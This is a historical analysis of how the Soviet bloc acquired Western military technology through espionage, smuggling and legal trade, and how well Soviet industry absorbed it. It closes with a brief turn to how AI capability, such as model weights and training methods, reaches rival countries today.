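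The panel's conclusion still holds for basic research, mostly because there is little evidence against it. The VPK mainly sought other things from universities, and the successes that American officials publicised were in engineering. But the GKNT's requests for fundamental science did not go through the VPK, so the VPK's records would not show the results. Any military benefit from basic science would also have taken longer to appear than the few years the records cover.

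The distinction matters for policy because the US government owned the technical reports and could withhold them without interfering with universities. The Director of Central Intelligence recommended procedures that would make Soviet collection slower and less certain. Conference papers were harder to control because conferences were held all over the world, and the US government could only have withdrawn the American contributions.

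Even for government reports, it is not clear that secrecy would have done more good than harm. The panel wrote its four tests for university research, but they can also be applied to the shuttle heating data that NASA released in June 1982. Only the United States had the data, because no other country had flown such a vehicle, and they had possible military uses. But they offered the Soviet military no significant near-term benefit, so by the panel's standards NASA was right to publish them. The Soviet shuttle Buran flew only once, six years later, which supports that judgement.

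## What did espionage and trade supply?

Spies and traders gave the Soviet military what it could seldom get from published work, such as detailed designs of American weapons and machines for building Soviet ones. *Dependence of Soviet Military Power on Economic Relations With the West*, an American intelligence report issued by the Director of Central Intelligence in November 1981, lists Soviet successes in about 16 fields of military technology. Clandestine collection had contributed to about ten, illegal trade to about ten and legal trade to about eight.

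Espionage and trade tended to supply different things. The Soviets used only clandestine collection to learn how the United States manufactured high explosives for nuclear weapons, and only trade to get their semiconductor production equipment. They also studied captured American equipment, including jet engines from Vietnam and a fighter's radar, which they obtained without espionage or trade.

### The fighter radar documents

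One of the most successful thefts involved the American F-18 fighter's "look-down/shoot-down" radar, which lets a pilot find and attack aircraft flying below him. The ground reflects far more energy than the target does, so the radar uses frequency to tell them apart. An object approaching the radar shifts the frequency of the echo by 2*v*/*λ*, where *v* is the closing speed and *λ* is the wavelength. With a wavelength of three centimetres and a closing speed of 300 metres a second, the shift is 20,000 hertz in a signal of 10 billion hertz. The ground's echo shifts too, because the fighter is moving, so the radar sorts the echoes into narrow frequency bands and picks out those that don't match the ground.

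An algorithm called the fast Fourier transform does the sorting quickly enough for combat. For 1,024 samples of the signal, it takes about 10,000 steps, compared with about a million for a direct calculation.

According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, American documents on the F-18's radar gave Soviet engineers the technical basis for the radars of their newest fighters. The engineers adopted American methods of component design, fast Fourier transform algorithms, terrain-mapping functions, and techniques for sharpening the radar image in real time. The American mathematicians James Cooley and John Tukey had published the fast Fourier transform in 1965, so the Soviets could have learned the mathematics from their paper, but they presumably lacked a proven way to make it work inside a fighter. The Corson panel had argued that papers seldom convey this kind of know-how. The F-18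 documents did, probably because American engineers had written them for colleagues building the same radar.

Together with papers on the F-14, the documents also helped the Soviets write specifications for equipment to jam both American radars. They prompted two long-term projects to design a new radar-guided air-to-air missile.

Soviet industry estimated that the F-18 documents saved it about five years of development and the equivalent of $55 million. American analysts called this one of the most successful exploitations of a single piece of Western technology. But $55 million is about 2.5 per cent of the savings that Soviet industry claimed for everything it acquired from 1976 to 1980. The white paper also concedes that the Soviets took about as long as before to field advanced weapons. They apparently used the time saved to build better radars rather than to put new fighters into service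 five years sooner.

The white paper credits the KGB and GRU with obtaining the American fighter radar documents but does not say how or from whom. The 1987 National Academies panel, which had seen secret evidence, gave look-down/shoot-down radar as its example of a significant loss through espionage. This is one of the few cases where published sources establish both who collected the technology and how.

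### William Bell

William Bell's case shows how such documents could leave a company. Time's *Neighbors, yes. And spies?* reported that Bell was 61 and had worked at Hughes Aircraft for 29 years when the case became public in 1981. Newsweek's *Poland's Man in Playa Del Ray* (1981) reported that he had money trouble after a messy divorce and a second marriage. In 1977 he met Marian Zacharski, the Polish intelligence officer who later paid him, because they lived in the same apartment complex.

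Bell photographed classified documents and delivered the film to Polish agents at secret meetings in Europe. He worked on experimental radars and on air-to-air and surface-to-air missiles, so his job gave him access to the material. He testified that the Poles paid him about $95,000 in cash and gold, though most accounts say $110,000.

Hughes's own security measures do not seem to have exposed Bell. CrimeReads, a website about crime writing, reports that the tip came from an agent of a CIA officer named Palevich, and that the CIA hid the agent's identity from the FBI. The FBI then watched Bell and Zacharski for 250 days and found hardly any evidence of espionage, while the two men carried classified documents onto aeroplanes. Bell pleaded guilty and testified against Zacharski, who received a life sentence. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Swaps 4 Spies for 25 Jailed in East Bloc* (1985) reports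 that the United States released Zacharski in June 1985, when it exchanged four Eastern bloc spies for 25 prisoners from East German and Polish jails.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that Bell saved the Soviets several tens of millions of rubles and advanced their technology by about five years by letting them use proven American designs. Even 20 million rubles would be worth about $32 million at the white paper's rate for research savings, or nearly 300 times what the Poles paid Bell.

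The estimated savings from Bell's material and from the F-18 documents are similar, at about five years and tens of millions of rubles each. Hughes, Bell's employer, made the F-18's radar, so adding the two savings together may count some of the same material twice. However, the white paper does not link the two cases, and Bell may not have supplied the F-18 documents.

Polish intelligence also ran James Harper, an American electronics engineer. His girlfriend, whom he later married, had access to missile defence contracts at Systems Control, a California firm. Harper supplied dozens of documents on possible missile defences and ways of basing intercontinental missiles. Unlike Bell's documents, which helped Soviet engineers build things, these showed Soviet planners what the United States might build next.

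American analysts thought the East European services might have been more successful than the Soviets against the most important defence technology in the United States. They believed that only a small percentage of the roughly 10,000 classified documents the Soviet bloc obtained each year came from Soviet intelligence operations in the United States. Part of the reason was that American technology was also available abroad, at subsidiaries and at foreign firms that helped make American weapons. In a 1984 estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence described Western Europe and Japan as easier places than the United States to collect controlled American technology.

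### The trade diversion programme

A factory could make only limited use of a stolen design without the equipment to make the product. The trade diversion programme, which ran separately from the VPK's, supplied that equipment. Ministries asked for machine tools, computers and test equipment, and sometimes for complete production lines or plants.

The programme's headquarters was apparently the Main Engineering and Technical Administration of the Ministry of Foreign Trade. Its staff grew from about 12 in 1970 to about 70 in 1983. Most were intelligence officers, in separate KGB and GRU groups. Espionage and trade were therefore hard to separate on the Soviet side, although the officers mostly negotiated purchases and had little need to recruit agents.

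The Soviets concentrated on equipment for making microelectronics. They bought it for every stage of production: preparing silicon wafers, making the masks that carry the circuit pattern, building the circuits on the wafers, and assembling and testing the finished chips. In one year in the early 1970s, their illegal purchases included 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon; 99 diffusion furnaces, which add the impurities that make it work as a circuit; ten mask aligners; and three testers for finished circuits. The following year they diverted another 24 crystal pullers and 64 furnaces.

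By the early 1980s the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western microelectronics equipment, according to a chart in the white paper. That total includes equipment that was not under Western export controls. Elsewhere the white paper gives a minimum of several thousand pieces for illegal purchases alone, which is hard to reconcile with the chart. The lower figure is safer. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* estimated that the Western equipment and know-how the Soviets had acquired could meet all their military needs for microelectronics, or half of their total needs.

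Private traders did most of the smuggling. American analysts identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions, and believed there were many more. Some traders worked for a fixed fee and others for a percentage of the purchase price. They set up front companies, found the goods, arranged shipping and storage, and sometimes installed and serviced the equipment. The Soviets usually paid by letter of credit and held many of the negotiations in Moscow.

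This arrangement carried little risk for the Soviets. A trader might not know whether his customer was a trade official or a KGB officer, and usually did not care. If the police caught him, he could reveal little about Soviet intelligence. The Office of the Secretary of Defense therefore thought stricter enforcement of trade law might work better against these traders than counterintelligence.

The two Soviet programmes also overlapped. In the late 1970s the VPK programme obtained about 700 embargoed dual-use products a year, mainly for copying. That was 7 to 12 per cent of its hardware if it obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces a year, as it did in the early 1980s. A diverted machine could therefore appear in the VPK's statistics or in no published statistics, depending on which programme ordered it.

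### Richard Mueller's VAX computers

Richard Mueller, the West German trader with more than 75 firms, had been obtaining technology for the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s. By 1978 he dealt almost exclusively with Soviet foreign trade officials, some of whom were intelligence officers. Over the next five years he delivered computers and equipment for making microelectronics worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. His best-known operation involved seven VAX computers, made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation, and went as follows:

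1. Soviet engineers wanted VAX computers because they could use them to design chips. CoCom's rules kept such computers from the Soviet bloc.
2. Mueller met his Soviet customers in Moscow, where Western police could not watch him.
3. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought the computers in the United States, with related hardware and software. The Soviet Union did not appear as the buyer.
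4. The equipment left the United States for onward shipment to the Soviet Union.
5. In late 1983 Swedish and West German authorities seized much of it on the way, but some of it reached the Soviet Union.

Mueller was still free in 1987, although both West Germany and the United States wanted him. The seizure was a success for Western customs, but it came after years of deliveries.

Investigators had the same partial success with the shipment of computers that they uncovered in July 1986. It went to Belgium and then to a Turkish buyer in Austria, where they seized it after some components had reached the Soviet Union. The 1987 National Academies panel found such shipments hard to stop because customs officers had too much trade to inspect, needed technical skill to recognise mislabelled equipment, and were reluctant to open sealed shipments in customs-free zones without strong evidence. The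 panel thought that businessmen offered the best chance of catching diverters, since they might notice an unfamiliar company placing an odd order, but it found that governments had mostly failed to ask them for help.

The panel argued that losing a few units of most products would have little military effect, but it made an exception for "keystone equipment", which a factory uses to produce large quantities of something else. A single missile guidance computer might end up in a laboratory, but a computer used to design chips can contribute to every weapon that uses those chips. The panel did not say whether the VAX was keystone equipment, but the Soviets wanted it for that kind of use.

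### What the Soviets bought legally

The Soviets bought some of their most useful equipment legally. According to the Director of Central Intelligence, they spent about $50 billion on Western machinery, equipment and other technology between 1970 and 1984. The Kama truck plant accounted for $1.5 billion of that, or about 3 per cent.

The military gains from the Kama truck plant are hard to measure. Its trucks did go to Soviet forces in Afghanistan, but the armed forces had first claim on Soviet industry and could probably have taken trucks from other factories. If so, civilians gained most from the Western equipment, because without it they would have had fewer trucks. The 1981 estimate by American intelligence agencies supports this reading. The agencies judged that a weaker economy would make Soviet military spending more painful but probably would not cut it for several years. But they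 expected Western sanctions to slow improvements in Soviet weapons if the sanctions lasted long enough.

The military gain was clearer when the Soviets bought something their own industry would have struggled to build. They bought two floating drydocks, which were the only ones in their main fleet areas that could service their largest warships. The CIA noted that Soviet shipyards could not have built such docks without expensive alterations that would have interrupted weapons programmes.

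The precision grinders that the Soviets bought from the West are the strongest example of a legal sale that contributed to a weapon. These machines made tiny, very smooth ball bearings. Ballistic missiles use gyroscopes for guidance, and rough bearings make gyroscopes drift. An error of one hundredth of a degree in a missile's direction would put its warhead about a kilometre off target after 10,000 kilometres.

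American intelligence agencies said in the 1981 estimate that imported machine tools had significantly improved Soviet production of miniature bearings for missile guidance. In its tables, the CIA described the improved accuracy of the newest Soviet intercontinental missiles as the most striking result of acquiring Western technology. It thought the acquisitions had "almost certainly" speeded up that improvement.

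However, the CIA did not say how much of the improvement came from the grinders. It also credited better guidance systems and better methods of calibrating them, and Western technology may have helped with those too. The Soviets might eventually have built adequate grinders themselves. It is reasonable to say the purchases helped make the missiles more accurate, but nobody has shown how much less accurate the missiles would have been without them. The National Academies panel cited the grinders only as an example of keystone equipment that the Soviets had once been able to buy legally. Because the sale was legal, efforts against spies and smugglers would not have stopped it. A CoCom government would have had to recognise the danger and refuse permission.

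### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In late 1983 and early 1984 the Soviets obtained several large milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, in breach of CoCom's rules. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the electronic controls and the software that let the machines cut complicated shapes. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*, part of the 1991 study, reported that the Soviets used the machines to mass-produce quieter propellers for their navy.

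A ship's propeller makes noise partly because bubbles form on its blades and collapse. A more precisely shaped blade produces fewer bubbles, but its curved surface is hard to cut. The Toshiba machines could cut it because they moved the tool and the workpiece along nine axes. The panel concluded that the new propellers substantially reduced the United States' ability to detect and track Soviet submarines and surface warships. It called the sale perhaps the most damaging illegal sale of the 1980s.

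The Soviets were already trying to make their submarines quieter. In 1981, before the sale, American intelligence agencies expected them to deploy a new class of quiet attack submarine in the 1990s. To help with this, the GRU had also obtained an acoustic spectrum analyser, which identifies the frequencies of the noise a submarine makes. The milling machines probably removed a manufacturing obstacle in work already under way, so they should not be credited with all of the reduction in noise.

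The manufacturers knowingly took part in this sale, whereas in most diversions the manufacturer believed it was selling to a legitimate customer. Japan and Norway both belonged to CoCom, so the sale also exposed the weakness of letting each government police its own exporters. In 1988 Congress responded with a law that barred companies convicted of such sales from exporting to the United States for two to five years. That threat could deter a large company that depended on American customers, but it meant much less to a trader like Mueller, who could replace one front company with another.

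### Which route mattered most?

The people who ranked these routes reached different answers, largely because they were comparing different things.

| Source | What was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Director of Central Intelligence, 1981 | Direct effect on Soviet weapons | Clandestine collection, illegal diversion and transfers through third countries mattered most |
| Director of Central Intelligence, 1984 | Value of each item of space technology to military programmes | Espionage came first |
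| Director of Central Intelligence, 1984 | Total contribution to the Soviet space effort | Other routes together contributed more than espionage |
| Director of Central Intelligence, 1984 | Long-term problem for the West | Diversion was "perhaps the most serious" |
| National Academies, 1987 | Significance of the technology lost | Espionage came first |
| National Academies, 1991 | Number of successful acquisitions by 1990 | Diversion and legal sales in third countries made up the majority |

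The 1987 panel also reported that senior intelligence officials ranked espionage first, diversion second and uncontrolled technology third. That ranking seems to conflict with the 1984 estimate, which credited other routes more than espionage for the Soviet space effort as a whole.

Both can be right, because the route that supplies the most valuable individual items may not supply the most total value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spies obtained 100 items worth ten units each to Soviet engineers, while all other routes supplied 5,000 items worth one unit each. Espionage would then have supplied only 1,000 of the 6,000 units, or a sixth. The 1984 estimate describes this situation, since American intelligence agencies believed Soviet spies had obtained only a modest amount of classified and proprietary space technology.

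The 1987 panel did not define "significant". If the panel meant the value of individual losses, its ranking agrees with the estimate. If it meant the total for all weapons, both rankings could still be right, because the estimate covered only space technology, which was unusually open. A stolen radar design would probably matter more to weapons as a whole than to spacecraft.

The estimate's warning about diversion concerned the future, so it does not contradict either ranking. The declassified text does not fully explain the warning, but there are two likely reasons. First, production equipment stays useful longer than most stolen documents. A document about a particular radar loses value when the Americans replace the radar, whereas a chip factory can supply parts for several generations of weapons. Second, the West had already done more about spies than about diversion. The agencies thought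 counterespionage had probably been the West's most effective response and had undoubtedly hurt Soviet operations over the previous two years. They also expected the current efforts to enforce CoCom's controls to reduce diversions, even if those efforts only partly succeeded.

The evidence may also make diversion look smaller than it was. The 1987 panel warned that the few cases of espionage and diversion uncovered might not be representative, and it had no doubt that many diversions escaped detection. Vetrov's papers described the VPK's successes in unusual detail, but there was no comparable Soviet record of the trade diversion programme. Espionage therefore probably looks more important relative to diversion than it was, though no one can say by how much.

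All of these rankings treat the routes as if each made a separate contribution, which can mislead. For example, the Ministry of Foreign Trade obtained a complete set of Western equipment for making printed circuit boards, and Soviet industry copied it for 11 assembly lines that served missile, armour and radar plants. The KGB obtained a Western system for testing the boards. If the plants needed both, losing either one would have removed most of the benefit, so an analyst could give nearly all the credit to the trade ministry or nearly all of it to the KGB.

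## Did the acquired technology narrow the gap with the West?

A stolen design or smuggled machine strengthened the Soviet Union only if Soviet engineers could turn it into a working product that factories could make. This step is called absorption, and counts of documents and machines are a poor measure of it. Soviet military projects used only about a fifth of the documents that collectors sent home. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet basic research was sound, but weapons-makers struggled to turn advanced devices into military hardware they could mass-produce.

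The number of VPK requirements grew by about 15 per cent a year. American analysts took this as a sign that Soviet industry still relied on Western solutions, and also that collection was succeeding. But growing demand can't show how well the Soviets absorbed what they got, because a ministry would ask for more whether it had made good use of its last acquisition or had failed to learn how to do the work itself.

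### Two verdicts on the gap

The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported in 1985 that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. It attributed most of this change to Western production equipment. Two years later the National Academies panel judged that the Soviets were on average 5–10 years behind in most kinds of dual-use technology and did not appear to be catching up.

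If the two dates are taken as 1975 and 1985, the 1985 estimate implies that Soviet microelectronics advanced from the West's 1963–65 level to its 1979–81 level, covering 14 to 18 years of Western progress in ten. That is possible for an industry installing thousands of Western machines, but the white paper does not explain how the estimate was made. Its analysts may have compared Soviet chips with their Western originals. If so, the estimated lag would depend on whether they counted from the first working sample or from mass production.

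The National Academies panel did not derive its figure either. It printed a Pentagon table comparing the two countries in 20 technologies, but the table shows only which country was ahead and where the balance was shifting, not the size of the lead in years. The panel had also seen secret intelligence. Its account of Soviet science came mainly from a centre that used more than 100 American scientists and engineers to evaluate Soviet publications in their fields. These evaluations are good evidence about Soviet laboratories but weaker evidence about factories. The white paper reports many deliveries of machines to the Soviet Union but much less about what the machines produced.

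Both verdicts can be right, because microelectronics received a great deal of diverted equipment and could have narrowed the gap while other fields did not. Each body also had a reason to prefer its own answer. The Pentagon wanted stricter controls, while the panel was weighing what controls cost American firms, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

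Neither verdict shows what would have happened without Western technology. A country that stays seven years behind the leader is advancing just as fast, and it might have fallen further behind without help. A narrowing gap is also ambiguous, because a lagging country can catch up without anyone teaching it, as Fred Bucy's task force pointed out in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). The leader has to work out each improvement alone, while the follower makes its own improvements and also picks up what spreads from the leader.

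The National Academies panel suggested that acquiring Western technology might have preserved or widened the Soviet lag, especially in computing, by making the Soviets dependent on outdated Western equipment. The white paper, by contrast, predicted that the gap would widen if the Soviets relied less on Western products.

The two bodies largely agreed about weapons in service. The panel found that Soviet weapons were often as modern as those the West had deployed, partly because the Soviets put great effort into producing them. It added that Western military hardware often lagged behind Western commercial products. A Soviet missile could therefore match an American one even though Soviet industry was years behind.

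The Pentagon also estimated, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could obtain what export controls denied it. The United States would then need to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to keep up. The American cost is exactly 14.6 times the Soviet saving at both ends of the range, so the analysts probably multiplied one by a constant to get the other. The panel found the Pentagon's 1985 study of these costs unconvincing.

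### Copying a chip

American analysts could trace most Soviet integrated circuits to a Western original. One of their best examples was the KR580IK80A, a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor. The Office of the Secretary of Defense noted that the Soviets had kept the end of the American part number to avoid confusion. The Soviets also copied circuits directly from a family made by Texas Instruments, Bucy's company, and had used them in strategic and tactical weapons since the mid-1970s.

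Copying a chip of that generation was laborious but feasible. The 8080A had only a few thousand transistors, so engineers could open the package, photograph the circuit layer by layer, trace the connections and redraw the masks. The white paper warned that copying newer chips would mean tracing hundreds of thousands of connections, understanding how they worked together and mastering more complicated manufacturing steps. Each copy would take much longer and need better Western equipment, so the analysts expected the gap in microelectronics to widen again.

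Manufacturing was a problem because photographs show what to make but not how to make it reliably. A common approximation for the share of chips that work is exp(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good plant has one defect per square centimetre and a poor plant has five. If a chip's area is 0.25 square centimetres, 78 per cent of the good plant's chips work, compared with 29 per cent of the poor plant's. If the area is one square centimetre, the figures are 37 per cent and less than 1 per cent. Even with the same drawings, the poor plant can make hardly any working chips of the larger size. Denser circuits reduce the share that work further because smaller specks of dust can ruin them.

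The National Academies panel reached a similar conclusion without calculations. It thought copying high-density chips was generally unproductive, because success depended more on a country's manufacturing ability than on the visible features of the device. It noted that American firms setting up plants abroad needed great care and considerable time to make the same product in quantity, even with all the equipment and every detail of the process.

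Soviet purchases of finished chips suggest that Western equipment did not enable Soviet factories to make all the chips the country wanted. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, trading companies may have shipped as many as 100 million finished chips a year to the Soviet bloc for direct use in Soviet systems. Many of these may have gone to civilian users, since the CIA thought that Soviet plants with Western equipment could meet all military needs.

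Copying also limited how far the Soviets could catch up. In the mid-1970s the VPK was asking for recent documents on IBM's 370 computers, which Soviet engineers used as the model for their Ryad series. The engineers could not start copying a machine until IBM had designed it, and while they copied it, IBM was working on its successor. This is one way acquisition could have kept the Soviets behind, as the 1987 panel feared.

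### What documents leave out

Bucy's task force had four subcommittees, for airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. Most members were company executives, including Gordon Moore of Intel. According to the Defense Science Board, all four subcommittees concluded that the essence of a technology was "the detail of how to do things". Companies learned this know-how slowly and were unlikely to give it away by accident, but they could teach it to others.

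The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. The table lists seven of them, each with the Soviet route most like it. The task force did not make these comparisons, and they are only approximate.

| Rank out of 17 | Way of transferring technology | Similar Soviet route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factories that the supplier builds and hands over ready to run | Legal purchase of whole plants |
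| 4 | Technical exchange with continuing contact | Long-term agreements with Western firms |
| 5 | Training in advanced technology | Long research visits |
| 7 | Engineering documents and technical data | Espionage |
| 11 | Production equipment without know-how | Diversion through front companies |
| 14 | Products without operating or maintenance data | Single specimens bought for copying |
| 16 | Commercial literature | Collecting brochures and catalogues |

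The ranking follows from how people learn. They ask for specific information, try it, find a new problem and ask again, usually for several years. A spy could deliver a drawing but could seldom answer follow-up questions about it. The VPK could issue another request, but each year collectors fully or partly met only about a third of its requirements.

The missing know-how also differed between industries. It was mainly in design and development for jet engines, where much of the underlying science was public, and in manufacturing for semiconductors. Stolen design papers would therefore have helped Soviet engine designers more than Soviet chip-makers.

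The ranking was a judgement, and the task force itself called it "obviously arbitrary". The task force recommended that the government stop controlling most finished products, and six of its 15 members, including Bucy, worked for companies that might benefit from this. The other nine were government officials. The Office of the Secretary of Defense disagreed in 1985, arguing that protecting dual-use products was just as important as protecting know-how because the Soviets gained in the long term even from equipment that came without instruction.

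The task force and the white paper disagreed less than it seems, since the task force also wanted tight control of the keystone equipment on which a production line depends. They differed over ordinary production equipment. The task force ranked it 11th when it came without know-how, whereas the white paper credited production equipment with most of the Soviet progress in microelectronics. But the task force also noted that particular machines could let a country with a developed technical base expand production rapidly. Soviet chip-makers probably had a base good enough to run the machines but not to design the next generation.

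According to the task force, a receiver of technology needed a clear goal with money behind it, competent people, and industries that could supply parts and instruments. It believed the Soviet Union had all of these. The Soviet defence industries had priority for money and people, but they depended on a civilian economy that often failed to deliver parts.

### How science fed Soviet weapons design

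*Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander 1982) was the Rand Corporation's study of this problem for the Corson panel. It combined Alexander's earlier research with that of others because the panel's schedule left no time for new work. Alexander warned that little was known about how science becomes useful products in any country, and less about how it did so in the Soviet Union.

Soviet designers avoided new technology and used proven parts wherever they could, because they could not rely on unfamiliar suppliers and the military insisted that they deliver what they had promised. American specialists who examined the Soviet SA-6 anti-aircraft missile found its engine "unbelievably simple but effective". The engine had no fuel pumps or fuel controls, so it lost performance outside the conditions it was designed for. The missile shared components with other missiles that the Soviets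 had deployed over more than ten years.

Cautious weapon designers had little use for newly published physics research. Alexander found that civilian scientists contributed mainly before a weapon's formal development began. They tested new ideas, reduced the risks and showed that a component could work, and designers would adopt it only after that. Once development had started, the scientists mostly solved narrow problems. At a nuclear physics institute attached to Moscow State University, most military contracts lasted about six months.

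But these links were growing. The Soviet leadership had encouraged institutes to earn money from contracts. In 1975 contracts, including civilian ones, paid for about 12 per cent of the work of the main Academy of Sciences and 38 per cent of the Ukrainian academy's. Counts based on the testimony of émigré scientists suggested that almost half of the Academy's institutes had done some military research. Alexander concluded that Soviet scientific contacts with the West had become more likely to help the Soviet military.

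Alexander's study therefore both supports and weakens the Corson panel's doubts about near-term military benefits. Conservative designers would delay the effects of Western science without necessarily preventing them. A Western idea that reached an Academy institute in 1978 might not appear in a weapon until the 1990s, long after the period that the VPK's published figures cover. Alexander's evidence about the scale of military work was second-hand, and many of the scientists he described did not know who would use their results.

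Like the Corson panel, he distinguished theory, knowledge of who was doing what, know-how and equipment. The Soviets were often equal to the West in theory and weakest in laboratory equipment, and know-how was often missing. He gave the Tu-4 bomber and more recent copies of integrated circuits as examples of projects that took years. Soviet engineers told him that copying had delayed their own work by almost as long as it took to master the foreign design, but he cautioned that they might have been making excuses for lagging behind the Americans.

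Information about who was working on what could matter even when it conveyed no technique. Soviet officials had doubted the physicist Leonid Rudakov's fusion programme, but he claimed that it received full funding after a major article on beam weapons in an American magazine mentioned him by name.

### The evidence from East Germany

The Soviet records describe the technology that arrived, but nobody has used them to measure how much the economy gained from it. East Germany provides better data because some files of its secret police, the Stasi, survived. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch collected Western technology much as the VPK's collectors did, and state companies gave it lists of what they wanted.

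The historian Kristie Macrakis has used these files to trace individual requests, including one concerning the one-megabit memory chip that the optical and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena was trying to produce. In a passage quoted in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), she describes Wolfgang Biermann's request for documents and samples in November 1986. Stasi sources delivered manufacturing information 18 months later, in May 1988, followed by a memory chip in June and the chip's technology in September. According to the files, several of these items only "partly" met the request.

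Macrakis also found that East German engineers had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers by 1970, including the IBM 360. By 1973 the state company Robotron was building only 80 to 100 computers a year. She concluded in a 2008 book that the Stasi's technical espionage had ultimately failed. In her view, secrecy clashed with the openness science needs, and the more the country spent on stealing technology, the more its own research suffered.

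The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson came to a more favourable conclusion. They used a Stasi database that recorded 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from Western sources between 1968 and 1989. Stasi evaluators entered the date, the source and keywords describing the content of each item. Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to assign about 152,000 of the items to 16 industries. About 100,000 of these concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

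They then tested whether the productivity gap between West and East Germany in each industry shrank more after the Stasi had received more information relevant to that industry. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour do not explain. They controlled for the initial gap and for each country's own research, which they estimated from patent applications.

In the 2017 version, a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information reduced the productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. The economists ran a placebo test to check that they had not just found industries that were growing anyway. The Stasi's information had no effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany benefited.

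They also repeated the analysis using changes in the flow when informants stopped reporting, and found somewhat larger effects. This check is less convincing because they could not establish why the informants had stopped. If some stopped because their industry had less worth stealing, the change in the flow depended partly on how the industry was doing.

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020), the published version of the study, estimates that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. If East German industry had been 40 per cent as productive as West German industry, for example, it would have been about 35 per cent as productive without the espionage. The 2017 simulation implied a much smaller effect, with the ratio only about 2 or 3 per cent lower. Espionage narrowed the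 gap in both versions, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Even by the larger figure, most of the gap remained. In the 2017 version, the East German electronics industry had a productivity gap of 416 per cent in 1989, which would have been 562 per cent without espionage. Espionage slowed the country's decline relative to the West. This helps to explain why the economists called the programme a success and Macrakis called it a failure. They compared East Germany with what it would have been without espionage, while she judged whether it had learned to innovate.

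They agreed with her that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. Their evidence is a fall in patent applications, which may exaggerate the effect because a company could not easily patent a design it had stolen. Their data also end in 1989, so they leave out any damage that appeared later.

Like the VPK's figures, the database does not separate stolen secrets from open material. The most productive source, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344 items between 1982 and 1989, or almost two a day. At that rate he was probably gathering many of them in bulk from open sources. The results therefore measure the value of what the Stasi collected from both secret and open sources, not of espionage alone.

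The study covers civilian industry but not military or aerospace work, so its percentages can't be applied to Soviet weapons. It is still the best evidence against the common view that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) took that view, but accepted that the German results showed espionage working in at least some cases.

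### What absorption meant for each channel

Most of the German gains came from relatively few high-quality items, and industries closer to the Western frontier gained more. This fits the Soviet experience with stolen documents. The F-18 papers were valuable because Soviet engineers were already building fighter radars and could use American solutions to problems they understood. The same papers would have been of little use to a country without a radar industry. The number of classified documents the Soviet bloc obtained, about 10,000 a year, is therefore a poor measure of what espionage contributed.

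The Soviets absorbed Western publications most easily in theoretical work, where they needed help least. Publications could not supply the missing manufacturing skills, but they could show the Soviets which approaches had worked and spare them the work of trying the others. Long research visits could have supplied some know-how, but a scientist returning to an Academy institute was still several organisations away from the factory that would have to use what he had learned.

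Samples became less useful for copying as products grew more complex. The National Academies panel noted that taking a component apart could still help the Soviets design countermeasures or reassure them that a design had succeeded in the West. It thought these uses mattered mainly for purely military items.

Using Western production equipment was easier than copying a sample product, because some of the know-how was built into the machine. But a factory that could run the machine did not necessarily know how to build a better one. The Soviets had to keep buying or smuggling new generations of equipment, so CoCom's export controls could still be of some use after a shipment had got through.

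The most effective method on Bucy's list was the legal purchase of a complete factory, because the Western seller had a contract to make it work and a reason to teach the buyer. However, the Soviets used such deals largely for civilian industry, where managers often ignored orders to innovate because they feared missing their production quotas. The defence industries had the priority and the engineers to make better use of that teaching, but for the most sensitive technology they had to rely on stolen documents and smuggled machines, without any instruction from the makers.

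## By which routes does AI capability reach rivals today?

Most arguments about the spread of AI capability are about Chinese companies catching up with American ones. The research institute Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025 the most capable model always came from an American company, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. In 2026 American officials said the gap was short largely because Chinese firms were copying American models.

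A developer makes a model by passing huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers called weights until the model works well. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, listed four things a rival might want: the finished weights, the training methods, the training data and the chips. Helen Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until 2023. She put the weights first, because a thief would get the model's abilities without spending the months and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training takes. Training methods are easier to take, since a single sentence may convey one.

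### Published papers and independent invention

AI developers everywhere have built on published research. Google researchers described the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper. Leading American companies have since become more secretive. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety.

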